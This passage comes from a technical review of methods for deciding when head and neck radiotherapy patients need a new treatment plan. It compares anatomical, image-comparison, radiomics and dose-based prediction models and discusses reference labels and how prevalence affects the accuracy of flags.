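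The rate of weight loss was a poor and late predictor of re-planning at McGill, even though weight loss was the most common reason for a re-plan there. The rate did not differ noticeably between the two groups until fraction 18, five fractions after the average re-plan request. The rate of neck volume loss differed from fraction 6. Weight is measured for the whole body, but the plan depends on a few centimetres of tissue around the target volume. Staff also recorded weight less regularly than they took scans, which may explain part of the delay.

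To combine the measurements, the group trained three machine learning models, for use after fractions 5, 10 and 15. The candidate inputs for each model were the measurements up to that fraction and clinical information such as side effects, cancer stage and smoking history. An automatic selection step kept the most useful inputs and dropped all the clinical information. All three models retained the average gap to the mask, the area under the jaw, and a measure of how much of the target volume still lay inside the body.

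The group reports the results as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false alarm rate as the threshold for flagging a patient moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is also the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen re-planned patient higher than a randomly chosen patient who was not re-planned. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, a department cannot use it to work out how many patients the model would miss at the threshold the department chose.

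| Model used after | Patients in the test set | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction 5 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Fraction 10 | 36 | 0.70 |
| Fraction 15 | 32 | 0.79 |

The test sets shrink because patients drop out of them once staff have requested a re-plan. The dip at fraction 10 is probably noise, since two more weeks of scans are unlikely to make prediction harder. An AUC can easily be off by 0.15 in either direction on test sets of this size.

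The models may add little to the best single measurement. The rate of change in the average distance between the current and planned body outlines had an AUC of 0.80 on its own. The comparison is rough, because that figure is an average over fractions 7 to 25 in all 150 patients, whereas the models were tested on patients held back from training. Rios-Ibacache and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 43 measurements may be closely related, since nearly all of them describe the same shrinking neck. A department wanting to try this approach could reasonably start with one or two of these measurements.

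According to the paper, the models predicted re-planning early for 76% of the true positives, which are the patients a model correctly flagged, not all those who were re-planned. The figure is partly a result of the study design. Among re-planned patients, each test set included only those whose request came at or after the fraction in question, so a correct prediction could not be late.

The group's September 2025 preprint and the version published in January 2026 report these same results but different re-planning rates. In the preprint, Rios-Ibacache and colleagues wrote that their clinic re-plans about 9% of its head and neck patients each year. The published paper gives 37.8%, which is the share among patients eligible for the study. The AUC would be the same at either rate, but at 9% a much larger share of the model's flags would be false positives.

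At McGill, neck volume had fallen by about 6% when staff requested a re-plan. The second invented patient, who loses 0.3% per fraction, would pass 6% at fraction 21, and the Lausanne model would still not have flagged them. The two groups define the neck region differently, so this comparison is only approximate.

### Comparing whole images

The London alert, which Schaly and colleagues described in 2017, compares two CBCTs point by point rather than measuring a particular part of the body. Physicists normally use this method to check whether a machine delivers the planned dose.

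For each point in one scan, the software looks for a point in the other that is close to it in both position and brightness. It scores the match with a number called gamma:

γ = √[(distance / 3 mm)² + (difference in brightness / 30 HU)²]

HU stands for Hounsfield units, the brightness scale of CT. The software keeps the lowest gamma for each point, and a point fails if that gamma is above 1. For example, if the nearest tissue of the same brightness is 6 mm away, gamma is 2 unless a closer point of different brightness gives a lower value.

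Some points always fail because no two scans match perfectly, so the software measures how bad the mismatch is by taking the 80th percentile of the failed points' gamma values. It calculates this value for the patient's first two CBCTs as a baseline, then for the first CBCT paired with each later one. The score is the baseline value minus the later value. If the baseline were 1.50 and a later scan gave 1.65, the score would be −0.15. Three scores in a row at or below −0.11 trigger the alert.

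With two CBCTs a week, the sequence can't normally be completed before the fifth scan, at about fraction 11. The Lausanne model can raise a flag at fraction 5, but only because the department there scans at every session.

The 2017 study trained the alert on ten re-planned patients and tested it on 20 others. It caught every re-plan in the test group, with a false alarm rate of about 30%. The 2021 test covered 93 plans for 77 new patients. Schaly and colleagues judged that 34 of the plans had needed action, either because staff had ordered a new CT or because the project team found a significant change in retrospect. The alert's sensitivity fell to 76% and its false alarm rate rose to 37%.

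The alert can be compared directly with the therapists' own requests for image review. The therapists' figures below are calculated from the paper's counts of how often they and the alert agreed and differed.

| | Alert | Therapists | Either one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caught, out of 34 plans that needed action | 26 | 27 | 33 |
| False alarms, out of 59 that did not | 22 | 12 | 26 |

Used alone, the alert caught about as many cases as the therapists but raised nearly twice as many false alarms. However, the alert and the therapists mostly missed different cases. The alert caught six of the seven cases that the therapists missed, and the therapists caught seven of the eight that the alert missed. This supports using the alert as a second check, but not as a reason for therapists to look less carefully.

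Most of the alert's misses occurred because the patient's shoulders lay differently in the first two scans, which made the baseline mismatch so large that later changes did not stand out. Schaly and colleagues suggest comparing with the planning CT instead, but brightness values differ between the two kinds of scanner.

A department could lower the threshold to get fewer false alarms. At −0.16, there would have been 15 false alarms instead of 22, but also two more misses. Repeated alarms might annoy staff more, and in half of the 22 false alarms, the alert would have gone off again at every later CBCT. Schaly and colleagues propose letting departments switch the alert off in the last week of treatment.

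The London and Lausanne figures are not directly comparable because the groups counted early flags differently. In London, an alert counted as correct only if it came within three fractions of the decision to re-scan, and in 2017 the researchers scored anything earlier as a false alarm. In Lausanne, a flag counted as a success however early it came. Many of the Lausanne model's early flags, at an average of 8.4 fractions, would have been errors under London's rules. Neither study checked whether the plan was already failing when the flag came up, so nobody knows which rule is fairer.

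### Predicting before treatment starts

Some groups build models to predict, before the first session, which patients are likely to need a new plan. A department could then book a mid-course CT and set aside staff time for those patients. Most of these models use radiomics, which turns a region of a scan into hundreds of numbers that describe its shape, brightness and texture.

The first such model for cancer of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose, came from Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Hong Kong. Yu, Lam and colleagues (2019), in *Pretreatment Prediction of Adaptive Radiation Therapy Eligibility Using MRI-Based Radiomics*, extracted 479 features of the main tumour from each of two kinds of MRI scan. The best model used both kinds and had an average test AUC of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.928 to 0.933). Only 13 of the 70 patients had a re-plan, so the test set of 19 patients probably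 included three or four of them. The confidence interval is narrow because the result changed little when the group refitted the model many times and tested it on those same 19 patients, so it does not indicate how well the model would do on new patients.

It is also unclear why the model should work. Yu and colleagues expected the features to predict tumour shrinkage, but staff at this hospital began an adaptive review when a patient had lost more than 10% of their body weight, which tumour texture would not obviously predict. Larger or more aggressive tumours might lead to harsher treatment and more weight loss, but cancer stage was not significantly associated with re-planning in these patients. Starting weight, which averaged about 62 kg in both groups, was not significantly associated with it either.

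Later studies are larger. In *Predicting the need for a replan in oropharyngeal cancer*, Chinnery, Lang and colleagues (2023) used planning CTs from 315 patients with throat cancer, 78 of whom needed a re-plan. In a test set of 95 patients, a model built on clinical and dose information had an AUC of 0.66, and the best radiomics model had an AUC of 0.80. The confidence interval for the radiomics model runs from 0.69 to 0.90, so a study of this size can give only a rough estimate of its performance.

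Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the most elaborate model in *A Multi-Modal Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Eligibility for Adaptive Radiation Therapy*. It uses deep learning, in which a neural network finds its own features in the images, and combines a planning CT, two MRI scans and clinical data. The 305 patients came from the same Hong Kong hospital as those of Yu and colleagues. In test sets of 72 patients, the model had an average AUC of 0.907, a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 92%. Without the clinical data, the sensitivity was 76%, which means the model missed about one more of the 20 patients in a test set who had a re-plan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have learned local clinical preferences.

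Testing a model at a second hospital helps to show whether it works as well on patients from elsewhere. The review *Radiomics-driven multimodal integration in precision radiotherapy for nasopharyngeal carcinoma* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes one pre-treatment model that was tested this way. The model uses features of the lymph nodes in the neck to predict which patients' masks will stop fitting. Its AUC was 0.784 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.723 at another one in Hong Kong. The drop is modest, but the starting AUC was lower than the scores of 0.9 and above, none of which comes from an outside hospital.

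Clinicians could not tell from a pre-treatment score, even an accurate one, when a patient will need the new plan. The score also doesn't account for events during the course, such as whether the patient gets a feeding tube in the second week. Ma and colleagues suggest using these models as screening tools to select patients for objective reassessment. A department could use the score to decide who gets a scheduled scan, and wait for that scan before deciding whether to re-plan.

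## How do models that recalculate the dose decide?

A shrinking neck matters only if it changes the dose to the tumour or to healthy tissue. Dose-based models estimate that change from the treatment-day scan, but someone has to decide how much change justifies a new plan.

### From the daily scan to the daily dose

A typical calculation has five steps:

1. Correct the scan. Planning software uses the brightness of each point to work out how much radiation the tissue there absorbs. Scattered X-rays distort the brightness of a CBCT, so the software rescales it or applies a calibration curve for that scanner.
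2. Fill in what lies outside the scan. A CBCT often cuts off the shoulders, although some beams pass through them. The software fills the gap with the planning CT.
3. Carry the contours across. Deformable registration transfers the outlines of the organs and target volume from the planning CT to the new scan.
4. Recalculate the original plan. The software applies the same beams to the new anatomy.
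5. Compare the doses to each organ and the target volume with the plan and with a set of limits.

Some groups replace the first two steps by warping the whole planning CT to match the CBCT, as the Singapore researchers did. The warped scan has reliable brightness values and already includes the shoulders. Stanforth, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard cone‐beam CT‐based replan evaluation for head and neck proton therapy*, tested this in 28 evaluations of 19 patients at Emory University in Atlanta. They proposed that staff order a new CT or a new plan when D95, the dose that at least 95% of the target receives, has fallen by more than 2.6%. This trigger caught every case in which D95 had fallen by more than 3% on a reference scan, with a false alarm rate of 2%.

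The reference was a fresh CT, warped to match the patient's position on the treatment couch. Without the warping, the fresh CT had a false alarm rate of 6% at the same sensitivity. Staff can adjust a patient's position several times on the treatment machine, but they get only one set of images at the CT scanner. One patient's shoulders were positioned so differently at the scanner that the scan wrongly showed a drop in dose to the lymph nodes. A re-scan, which many departments treat as the final check, can therefore prompt an unnecessary re-plan. The 2% figure is probably optimistic, because Stanforth and colleagues chose their threshold on the same patients and had to correct some of the warped scans by hand.

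### From one session to the whole course

Most dose limits apply to the whole course, but a daily scan gives the dose for one session. The software has to add up the sessions so far and make an assumption about the rest. Barragán‐Montero, Van Ooteghem and colleagues (2023), in *Dosimetrically triggered adaptive radiotherapy for head and neck cancer*, did this for 38 patients at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, who had a scan at every session. They assumed that the remaining sessions would deliver the average of those already given:

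projected total = (N / n) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here N is the planned number of sessions, n is the number given so far, and d is the dose at each session. Two alternatives are to repeat the latest session's dose to the end, or to assume that the remaining sessions go to plan.

The choice can determine whether a patient is over a dose limit. In an invented example, a plan gives a parotid gland 0.70 Gy at each of 35 sessions, or 24.5 Gy in total. The gland actually receives 0.70 Gy at each of the first five sessions and 0.80 Gy at each of the next five, or 7.5 Gy after ten sessions.

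| Assumption about the other 25 sessions | Projected total | Over a 26 Gy limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned dose | 25.0 Gy | No |
| Average so far | 26.25 Gy | Yes |
| Latest dose | 27.5 Gy | Yes |

In Brussels, projections from the first week overestimated by 10 to 20 percentage points the share of patients who would be outside the limits at the end. From the second week they were much closer.

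RTapp, a commercial program, projects the total dose from the latest session. Once the patient has had at least five sessions, it also fits a straight line to the projected totals and extends it up to four sessions ahead. Suppose a parotid's projected total rises by 0.4 Gy per session, from 24.0 Gy at session 6 to 25.6 Gy at session 10. The line reaches 26.4 Gy at session 12, so a department with a 26 Gy limit would have two sessions' warning. Offline re-planning usually takes two to five days, so four sessions' warning could remove most of the delay.

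RTapp estimates the dose by warping the planned dose along with the anatomy instead of recalculating it from the beams. Researchers, one of whom co-founded the company that makes the program, ran it on past scans from 27 head and neck patients. They could not check its doses against a full recalculation because the version they used could not export the warped scans.

By RTapp's estimates, 18 of the 27 patients (67%) finished treatment outside a limit for target coverage or parotid dose. Some crossed a limit within the first three sessions, too early for treatment to have changed their anatomy. Their scans showed tilted heads and badly placed shoulders, which staff might correct with better positioning or a new mask. A dose trigger doesn't distinguish poor positioning from anatomical change, so someone has to look at the images before ordering a new plan.

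The parotid forecasts were fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.65 Gy four sessions ahead and 0.14 Gy one session ahead, though individual forecasts were wrong by as much as 5 Gy. The forecasts of target coverage were always too high, by an average of 3.2 percentage points four sessions ahead and 2.2 one session ahead. That error is serious for this program because the test set its warning at 95% coverage and its re-planning threshold at 93%. A forecast three points too high could show coverage above both levels when actual coverage is about to fall below them. The researchers checked forecasts only for patients who crossed a threshold, so they could not measure the false alarm rate.

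### Who sets the limits?

For the RTapp test, the researchers adapted the dose limits that doctors use when they approve a new plan. These limits differ between hospitals. The test used 20 Gy as the usual limit for the average dose to a parotid gland, while the Brussels team used 26 Gy for the gland on the opposite side from the tumour and 30 Gy for the other. An average dose of 23 Gy would therefore exceed the RTapp limit but meet both Brussels limits.

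Many parotid dose limits come from an expert group called QUANTEC. According to Beetz (2014), the group concluded that patients are less likely to lose most of their saliva in the long term if one gland receives under 20 Gy on average, or both receive under about 25 Gy. These limits help in planning treatment, but they don't show how much extra dose is worth the work of a re-plan.

The Brussels study shows how much depends on the person who sets the rules. A team of oncologists and physicists first chose ten limits from the literature, including 48 Gy for the spinal cord and 95% of the prescribed dose for the target's D95. They defined two flags:

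- An orange flag came up when the projected dose had moved in the wrong direction by more than a set tolerance. The oncologist would hear about it the same day, but treatment could continue.
- A red flag came up when the dose had moved by more than the tolerance and had also crossed the limit. A doctor would have to check the dose while the patient was on the couch.

The team tried tolerances of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. With the averaging method, the parotid in the table above would get a red flag at 5% and no flag at 10%.

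One physician then reviewed the dose figures for every patient at every session and assigned her own flags. The rules' flags matched hers poorly. At a tolerance of 10%, the rules identified 39% of her red flags. At 2.5%, they identified 84% but also produced 490 false red flags alongside 269 correct ones. They never identified more than 15% of her orange flags.

The main reason was that she paid almost no attention to organs at risk. All her red flags and over 99% of her orange ones concerned the target volume. The team worked out with her how she had been deciding and rewrote the rules:

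| | Orange flag | Red flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target volume | One of two coverage measures has fallen below plan and below its limit | Both have |
| Spinal cord and similar organs | Dose has risen by more than 20% of the limit but is still under it | Dose is above plan and above the limit |
| Parotids and similar organs | Dose has risen by more than 20% of the limit and is now over it | Never |

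The new rules caught 96% of the doctor's red flags and 84% of her orange ones. If colour is ignored, they missed only one of her 582 flags. But the team tested the rules on the same patients they had used to write them, so the figures show only how closely a few rules can imitate one doctor on cases she has already explained. Barragán‐Montero and colleagues say several physicians should ideally do the review. They also advise against treating the organ limits as firm, because the doctor had flagged too few organs to test them.

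Under the revised rules, the parotid on the side away from the tumour would need to receive 5.2 Gy more than planned to trigger even an orange flag. All three projections in the invented example are well below that. In the studies reviewed earlier, the parotids received most of the extra dose, but usually less than 5 Gy, so a department that adopted these rules would almost never act on the parotid dose it calculated every day.

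The limits also depend on the safety margin the department includes in the target. When the Brussels team reduced the margin from 4 mm to 2 mm for the same patients with the same anatomy, the number of patients with a red flag fell by a median of ten per week, out of 38.

### Predicting who will gain from a new plan

By contrast, a model from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, published in August 2026, is based only on healthy tissue. In *Predicting the benefit of adaptive radiotherapy in head and neck Cancer*, Lee, Aristophanous and colleagues (2026) used data from patients with throat cancer whom the hospital had routinely re-scanned and re-planned at about week 3. Because every patient had a new plan, the researchers could calculate how much each one gained from it without relying on a clinician's choice of whom to re-plan. Of the 80 patients, they excluded five with missing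 data and one with extreme values, leaving 74.

They first calculated the benefit of the new plan by comparing its dose with the old plan's on the week-3 CT, in five organs: the two parotid glands, the two submandibular glands (salivary glands under the jaw) and the oral cavity. For example, if the old plan would give a parotid 30 Gy and the new plan 24 Gy, the change is −20%. A sixth figure was the percentage change in the patient's complication probability (NTCP), which here is the modelled probability that the dose causes a dry mouth.

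The researchers put the six figures on a common scale and sorted the patients into two groups by k-means clustering. This method places two centres among the patients, assigns each patient to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its patients, repeating the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers labelled the 31 patients in the group with larger dose reductions high benefit and the other 43 low benefit. The groups differed most in the parotid with the higher planned dose, where the median reductions were about 27 percentage points apart.

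K-means returns two groups even if the benefit varies smoothly across patients, so patients on either side of the boundary may differ very little. The labels are also relative to this hospital's patients, so a patient in the low-benefit group may still have gained something. Nobody has checked whether patients in the high-benefit group had fewer symptoms.

The model then predicts the patient's group from the weekly CBCT taken closest to the re-scan. The software recalculates the original plan on the CBCT and works out the percentage change in average dose for each of the five organs. If the plan gave a parotid 26.0 Gy and the recalculation gives 29.9 Gy, the change is +15%. A logistic regression multiplies each change by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the patient belongs to the high-benefit group. For comparison,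 the researchers built a second model from changes in the same organs' volumes.

| Inputs | AUC | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in organ dose | 0.78 | 0.39 | 83% | 62% |
| Change in organ volume | 0.54 | 0.23 | 100% | About 15% |

The dose model flagged about 26 of the 31 patients with high benefit and 16 of the 43 with low benefit. A department that followed it would have made 42 new plans instead of 74, but five patients would have missed a relatively large reduction in dose. Lee and colleagues suggest that departments adjust the threshold based on how many re-plans they can manage and how many patients they are willing to miss.

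These results are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these patients. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, but all 74 patients came from one hospital. With so few patients, the AUC of 0.78 could easily be off by about 0.1 in either direction.

The organ with the largest weight in the model is not the best single predictor. The largest weight belongs to the submandibular gland on the more heavily irradiated side, where a dose change one standard deviation larger roughly triples the odds of high benefit. The same step for either parotid multiplies the odds by about 1.7. But the parotid on the more heavily irradiated side was the best single predictor, and the New York researchers recommend watching it if a department can watch only one organ. Its weight in the model is smaller because the two parotids tend to change together as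 the patient loses weight, so the regression divides their shared effect between them.

The volume model's near-random AUC is evidence against using gland shrinkage as a trigger, but not against the measurements from Lausanne and McGill. Those groups measured the neck and the body outline and predicted clinicians' decisions, which may not match the benefit in dose. In Atlanta, the change in body volume between the planning CT and the warped scan predicted re-plans with an AUC of 0.85. Staff there had based re-plans on target dose and were treating with protons, so that result may not carry over to ordinary X-ray treatment.

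Even a perfect dose calculation might not predict the benefit of re-planning exactly. Nuyts and colleagues cite a series of 15 patients in which new plans reduced the parotid dose even for those whose glands had not been receiving extra dose. A planner who starts again at week 3 may find a better plan than the original, especially if the tumour has moved away from a gland.

The New York model also leaves out the target volume and the spinal cord, so it could not replace the checks that lead to most re-plans. It would probably flag different patients than the Brussels rules would, even if both used identical doses.

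### Checking the dry-mouth formula

The New York team calculated the risk of at least moderate dry mouth six months after treatment from the average doses to the two parotids. "Ipsilateral" here means the gland with the higher planned dose, and "contralateral" the other one. The paper prints the formula as:

S = −8.13 + 0.17 × contralateral dose + 0.11 × ipsilateral dose

NTCP = eˢ / (1 + eˢ)

Suppose a patient would receive 25 Gy to the contralateral gland and 34 Gy to the ipsilateral one under the old plan. S is −8.13 + 4.25 + 3.74 = −0.14, and the risk is about 47%. A new plan that reduces the doses to 22 and 30 Gy lowers S to −1.09 and nearly halves the risk, to about 25%.

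The formula does not match the source the paper cites for it, a 2012 model by Beetz and colleagues. Langendijk, Hoebers and colleagues (2021), in *National Protocol for Model-Based Selection for Proton Therapy*, describe that model as having only two inputs: the contralateral dose, and whether the patient already had a slightly dry mouth before treatment. It has no term for the ipsilateral gland. They revised the model using 669 later patients. For a patient with no dryness beforehand, the revised version is:

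S = −1.507 + 0.052 × contralateral dose

With this formula, the same re-plan lowers the risk by four percentage points, from about 45% to 41%. The printed formula gives a drop of more than 20 points.

The two formulas give broadly similar risks for a typical patient. *Using Multivariate Regression Model with Least Absolute Shrinkage and Selection Operator (LASSO)* reports average doses in the 2012 study of 28.0 Gy to the contralateral gland and 35.2 Gy to the ipsilateral one. At those doses, the printed formula gives a risk of 62% and the Dutch revision 49%, while 83 of the 161 patients (52%) reported at least moderate dryness. The formulas differ mainly in how much each extra gray raises the risk, which is what a re-planning decision depends on.

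The choice of formula could change whether a patient gets a new plan. In the Netherlands, a patient can qualify for proton therapy if it is expected to lower the risk of a moderate side effect such as this one by at least 10 percentage points. The country's radiation oncology society agreed on that threshold. If a department applied the same threshold to re-planning, the invented patient would get a new plan under the printed formula but keep the old one under the Dutch formula.

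The printed coefficients may come from another model, or they may contain a mistake. The effect on the New York results is probably small, because the dry-mouth risk was only one of six values used in the clustering and the researchers rescaled it first. But a department should not use the formula to tell patients their risk. The formula also ignores the submandibular glands. The reference model in *Three-Dimensional Deep Learning Normal Tissue Complication Probability Model to Predict Late Xerostomia* includes them, along with the parotids and any dryness before treatment.

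### Parotid trends and radiation behind the patient

An earlier model, described in *A machine learning tool for re-planning and adaptive RT* (Guidi, Maffei and colleagues, 2016), used changes in parotid volume and dose in 90 patients from several Italian centres. It was a support-vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes of patient, trained on 41 of the patients and tested on the other 49. In the first three weeks, about 87% of cases stayed within tolerance. From the fourth week, an average of 58% fell into the class that might benefit from a new plan. A trigger that selects more than half of patients does little to limit demands on staff time, though two oncologists who reviewed the cases blind also favoured the fourth week for re-planning in 70% of them. Registration or software faults biased the result in 11% of cases.

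Other triggers use measurements of the radiation that passes through the patient instead of a daily scan. Many treatment machines have a flat imaging panel opposite the beam. As the neck gets thinner, more radiation reaches the panel. The measurement takes no extra time and gives the patient no extra dose, but it cannot show which organ is affected.

*Using eclipse scripting to fully automate in‐vivo image analysis* (Chalise and Bojechko, 2022) describes a system at the University of California San Diego. Each night, software compares the day's panel images with those from the patient's first session, in the area that roughly corresponds to the target. It emails a physicist if the average signal there has changed by more than 10% at one session or more than 3% at three sessions in a row. These thresholds mainly guard against treatment errors.

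To see whether the images could also prompt re-planning, Chalise and Bojechko tested five rules on 182 head and neck patients, 52 of whom physicians had re-planned. One of the two most sensitive rules flagged any change above 2%, ignoring the last five sessions. It flagged 33 of the 52 re-planned patients (63%) and 51 of the other 130, a specificity of 60%. That is only modestly better than chance, but the physicians had also decided without dose calculations, so some of the disagreements may be their errors.

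*The use of in-vivo dosimetry to identify head and neck cancer patients* (Fiagan, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2023) covers another 182 patients, in Belgium, 50 of whom had a new plan. The researchers scored each session's measurement with the gamma method that the London alert also uses, and a session failed if too few points matched. In 30 of the 50 patients, at least one session failed before the re-plan. The researchers report that only one of the 20 patients the panel did not pick up had a significant change in dose. Staff had re-planned three patients for clinical reasons that a radiation measurement cannot detect. The researchers recommend using the panel together with 3D scans.

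## What does a model's accuracy mean when its answers came from clinicians?

The Lausanne model's sensitivity of 93% means that it identified 93% of the patients who got a new plan, who may not be the same patients who needed one. The answer that researchers train and test a model against is called its reference label, and they can choose from three for re-planning.

| Reference label | Question it answers | Models that use it | Main weakness |
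|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' decision | Did staff re-plan this patient? | Lausanne, McGill, Hong Kong | Staff may have been wrong or short of time |
| Dose | Did the dose cross a limit, or would a new plan lower it? | New York, Calgary | Someone has to choose the limit |
| Outcome | Did the patient get a dry mouth, or did the cancer return? | None of the re-planning models described here | Slow to collect, and altered by the treatment itself |

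Wang and Wang (2026) draw a similar distinction in *CBCT-based adaptive radiotherapy and automated radiotherapy decision-making systems*. A model trained on clinicians' decisions learns to reproduce them, and one trained on dose criteria learns to predict dose, but neither necessarily identifies the treatment that will leave the patient better off.

### Copying the clinicians

Rios-Ibacache and colleagues define the need for a re-plan as the point when positioning the patient can no longer ensure adequate coverage of the target volume. But they labelled their patients by whether staff had re-planned them. They acknowledge that some patients who were not re-planned may have needed a new plan but not received one for unrecorded logistical reasons, and that some of the model's false alarms may be these patients. Flühmann and colleagues also acknowledge that subjective assessment, workflow constraints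 and each doctor's own practice may have influenced the label in Lausanne.

A model cannot separate these influences from medical need. Suppose a department is short of planners and leaves patients with moderate changes on their old plans. A model trained on its records will learn to recommend that such patients stay on their old plans, and will continue to do so after the department hires more planners.

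A model also cannot outperform clinicians when it is scored against their own decisions, because every disagreement counts as the model's error. In the Singapore study described earlier, only eight of the 17 patients whom staff re-planned had a failed plan by the researchers' dose criteria. A model that detected every failed plan with no false alarms would therefore flag only eight of those 17 patients. Scored against the staff's decisions, its sensitivity would be 47%, half that of the Lausanne model.

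A model that copies clinicians could still be useful if it reached the same decision earlier, but the Lausanne group treated the doctors' timing inconsistently. During training, the group penalised the software slightly for each fraction it was ahead of the doctor in flagging a patient, as if the doctor's date were correct. But when choosing among equally accurate versions, the group preferred the one that flagged earliest, as if the doctor had been late.

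Comparing a model with clinicians requires a reference that is at least partly independent of both. The London researchers had one because they also counted changes they found themselves in retrospect. Wang and Wang cite a similar comparison for cervical cancer, in which a model was right about adaptation in 85.5% of cases and a consensus of physicians in 79.5%. The consensus was counted as wrong in some cases, so it cannot have been the reference. The significance of the model's lead depends on how good that reference was.

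### Choosing a dose label

A dose label removes the clinician's habits from the answer, but somebody still has to decide how much dose is too much. Weppler, Quon and colleagues (2021), in *Determining Clinical Patient Selection Guidelines for Head and Neck Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, tried several definitions on 250 patients in Calgary. They recalculated the dose on each patient's last CBCT and labelled the patient a "violation" if it was too high by either of these rules:

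- If the original plan met the limit for an organ, the new dose had to reach the limit plus a tolerance.
- If the original plan already exceeded the limit, the new dose had to reach the planned dose plus the tolerance.

The tolerance, which allows for random day-to-day variation, was 2.2 Gy for the parotid glands, and the limit was 26 Gy. A gland planned at 27 Gy would therefore count as a violation after a rise of 2.2 Gy, to 29.2 Gy, while one planned at 20 Gy would count only after a rise of 8.2 Gy, to 28.2 Gy. This difference makes sense if the limit marks a real threshold for harm, but much less sense if every extra gray does some damage.

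By these rules, 20% of the patients had a violation for the brainstem or spinal cord, 27% for the parotids and 47% for the pharyngeal constrictor, a muscle used in swallowing. So the share of patients who "need" a review can more than double depending on which organ the researchers choose. Weppler and colleagues also tried labelling the worst quarter of patients for each organ, which fixes the share at 25% regardless of what happened to the dose.

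This label uses the last scan, when the patient has changed most, so it overstates what a new plan would have achieved over the whole course, a limitation noted in the paper. It also leaves out loss of target coverage, the problem that prompts most re-plans in some departments, because the deformable registration was too unreliable around the tumour for the group to model it.

Other researchers use anatomical change in place of both dose and decisions. Bollen, Onorati and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy to select nasopharyngeal cancer patients for adaptive radiotherapy*, measured the parotids, neck and air cavities of 47 patients in Leuven each week. They present the features that predicted large changes as risk factors for needing adaptive radiotherapy, although the cut-offs are based on the size of the anatomical change. One risk factor is a lymph node larger than 15 mm, which 42 of the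 47 patients had, so on its own it would hardly narrow the selection.

### Why nobody trains on outcomes

The Leuven study also shows why outcome labels are scarce. Only two of the 47 patients had a recurrence, and no model can learn much from two cases. Side effects such as dry mouth are far more common, but researchers have to follow patients for months and ask about their symptoms to record them.

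A model's predictions could be wrong even if it is trained on a large set of outcomes. If doctors re-plan the patients at greatest risk and the new plans work, those patients will do as well as everyone else, and a model trained on the outcomes could wrongly classify similar patients as low-risk. To avoid this, researchers need to know how similar patients fare without a new plan, which ordinary hospital records cannot reliably show.

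### Neck shape and the benefit of a new plan

The choice of label may explain an apparent conflict between two of the main studies. At McGill, the outer shape of the neck predicted who would get a new plan, with an AUC of 0.78 for the rate at which the average neck radius shrank. In New York, Lee and colleagues found that changes in organ volume barely predicted who would benefit from a new plan. The correlation between an organ's volume change and the benefit was never stronger than 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, whereas for changes in dose it ranged from 0.43 to 0.76.

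These studies can't establish that clinicians are reacting to a visible change that has little to do with benefit, because the McGill study measured the skin and the New York study measured the glands and the mouth. Their patients differed too. McGill's had cancers throughout the head and neck, whereas New York's all had throat cancer and a scheduled re-plan. The New York label also doesn't account for the target volume, which may end up in air when the neck shrinks.

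The 2021 Calgary study comes closer to a fair test because it tested outer measurements against a label based on dose. Its best model for the parotids used only the doses in the original plan and no measurements taken during treatment. For the brainstem and spinal cord, the group's simplified rule at first included a 5 mm change in neck diameter, but removing it lowered specificity by only six percentage points. Neck diameter is a cruder measurement than the McGill ones, so these results are not decisive.

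Neck shape is probably a fair guide to whether the target still lies inside the body and a good guide to what clinicians will do, but it seems a poor guide to whether a new plan would spare healthy tissue. To settle the question, a study would have to measure both neck shape and dose in the same patients and test each against what clinicians decided and whether a new plan would have spared healthy tissue. Flühmann and colleagues say their model needs a comparison with dose, and Rios-Ibacache and colleagues want to add dose measurements to theirs.

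### How many flags would be right?

Sensitivity and specificity don't tell a therapist how likely it is that a flagged patient needs a new plan. That also depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who need one:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a prevalence of 9%, the Lausanne model would correctly flag 84 of 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 127, so 40% of its flags would be correct. The table gives results for three prevalences, using a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 86% for Lausanne, and 83% and 62% for New York.

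| Patients who need a re-plan | Lausanne: flags that are right | Lausanne: unflagged patients who need one | New York: flags that are right | New York: unflagged patients who need one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 40% | 0.8% | 18% | 2.6% |
| 37.8% | 80% | 4.7% | 57% | 14% |
| 42% | 83% | 5.6% | 61% | 17% |

The bottom row is the share of New York's patients in the high-benefit group, and the other two rows are McGill's published re-planning rates. In a department with a low rate, most flags from either model would be wrong, and staff might stop taking them seriously. In a department with a high rate, a flag is more likely to be right, but an unflagged patient is also more likely to have been missed. With the New York figures and a prevalence of 42%, one in six unflagged patients would still be in the high-benefit group.

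The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every department. They may differ, because a department with few re-plans might have milder cases that are harder to classify.

McGill's own re-planning rate is uncertain. Rios-Ibacache and colleagues gave 9% in their preprint and 37.8% in the journal version, and both could be correct for different groups. The clinic's 137 re-plans took place over about seven years. That is roughly 19 a year, which would be 9% of patients in a department that treats 210 head and neck patients a year. But the journal version presents 37.8% as the rate for the whole clinic.

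The group trained its models on equal numbers of re-planned and other patients, which is a common way to help a model learn. The models' probabilities are therefore calculated as if half of all patients were re-planned. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of being re-planned, the corrected chance is 71% where the true re-planning rate is 37.8%, and 28% where it is 9%. A department would have to make this correction before showing the probability to a clinician.

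High prevalence also makes the cervical cancer model that Wang and Wang cite look better. About 92% of its recommendations to adapt were right, but its published accuracy figures are consistent with each other only if about three-quarters of the test cases needed adapting. If 9% had needed it, about 27% of the recommendations would have been right.

### What a miss is worth

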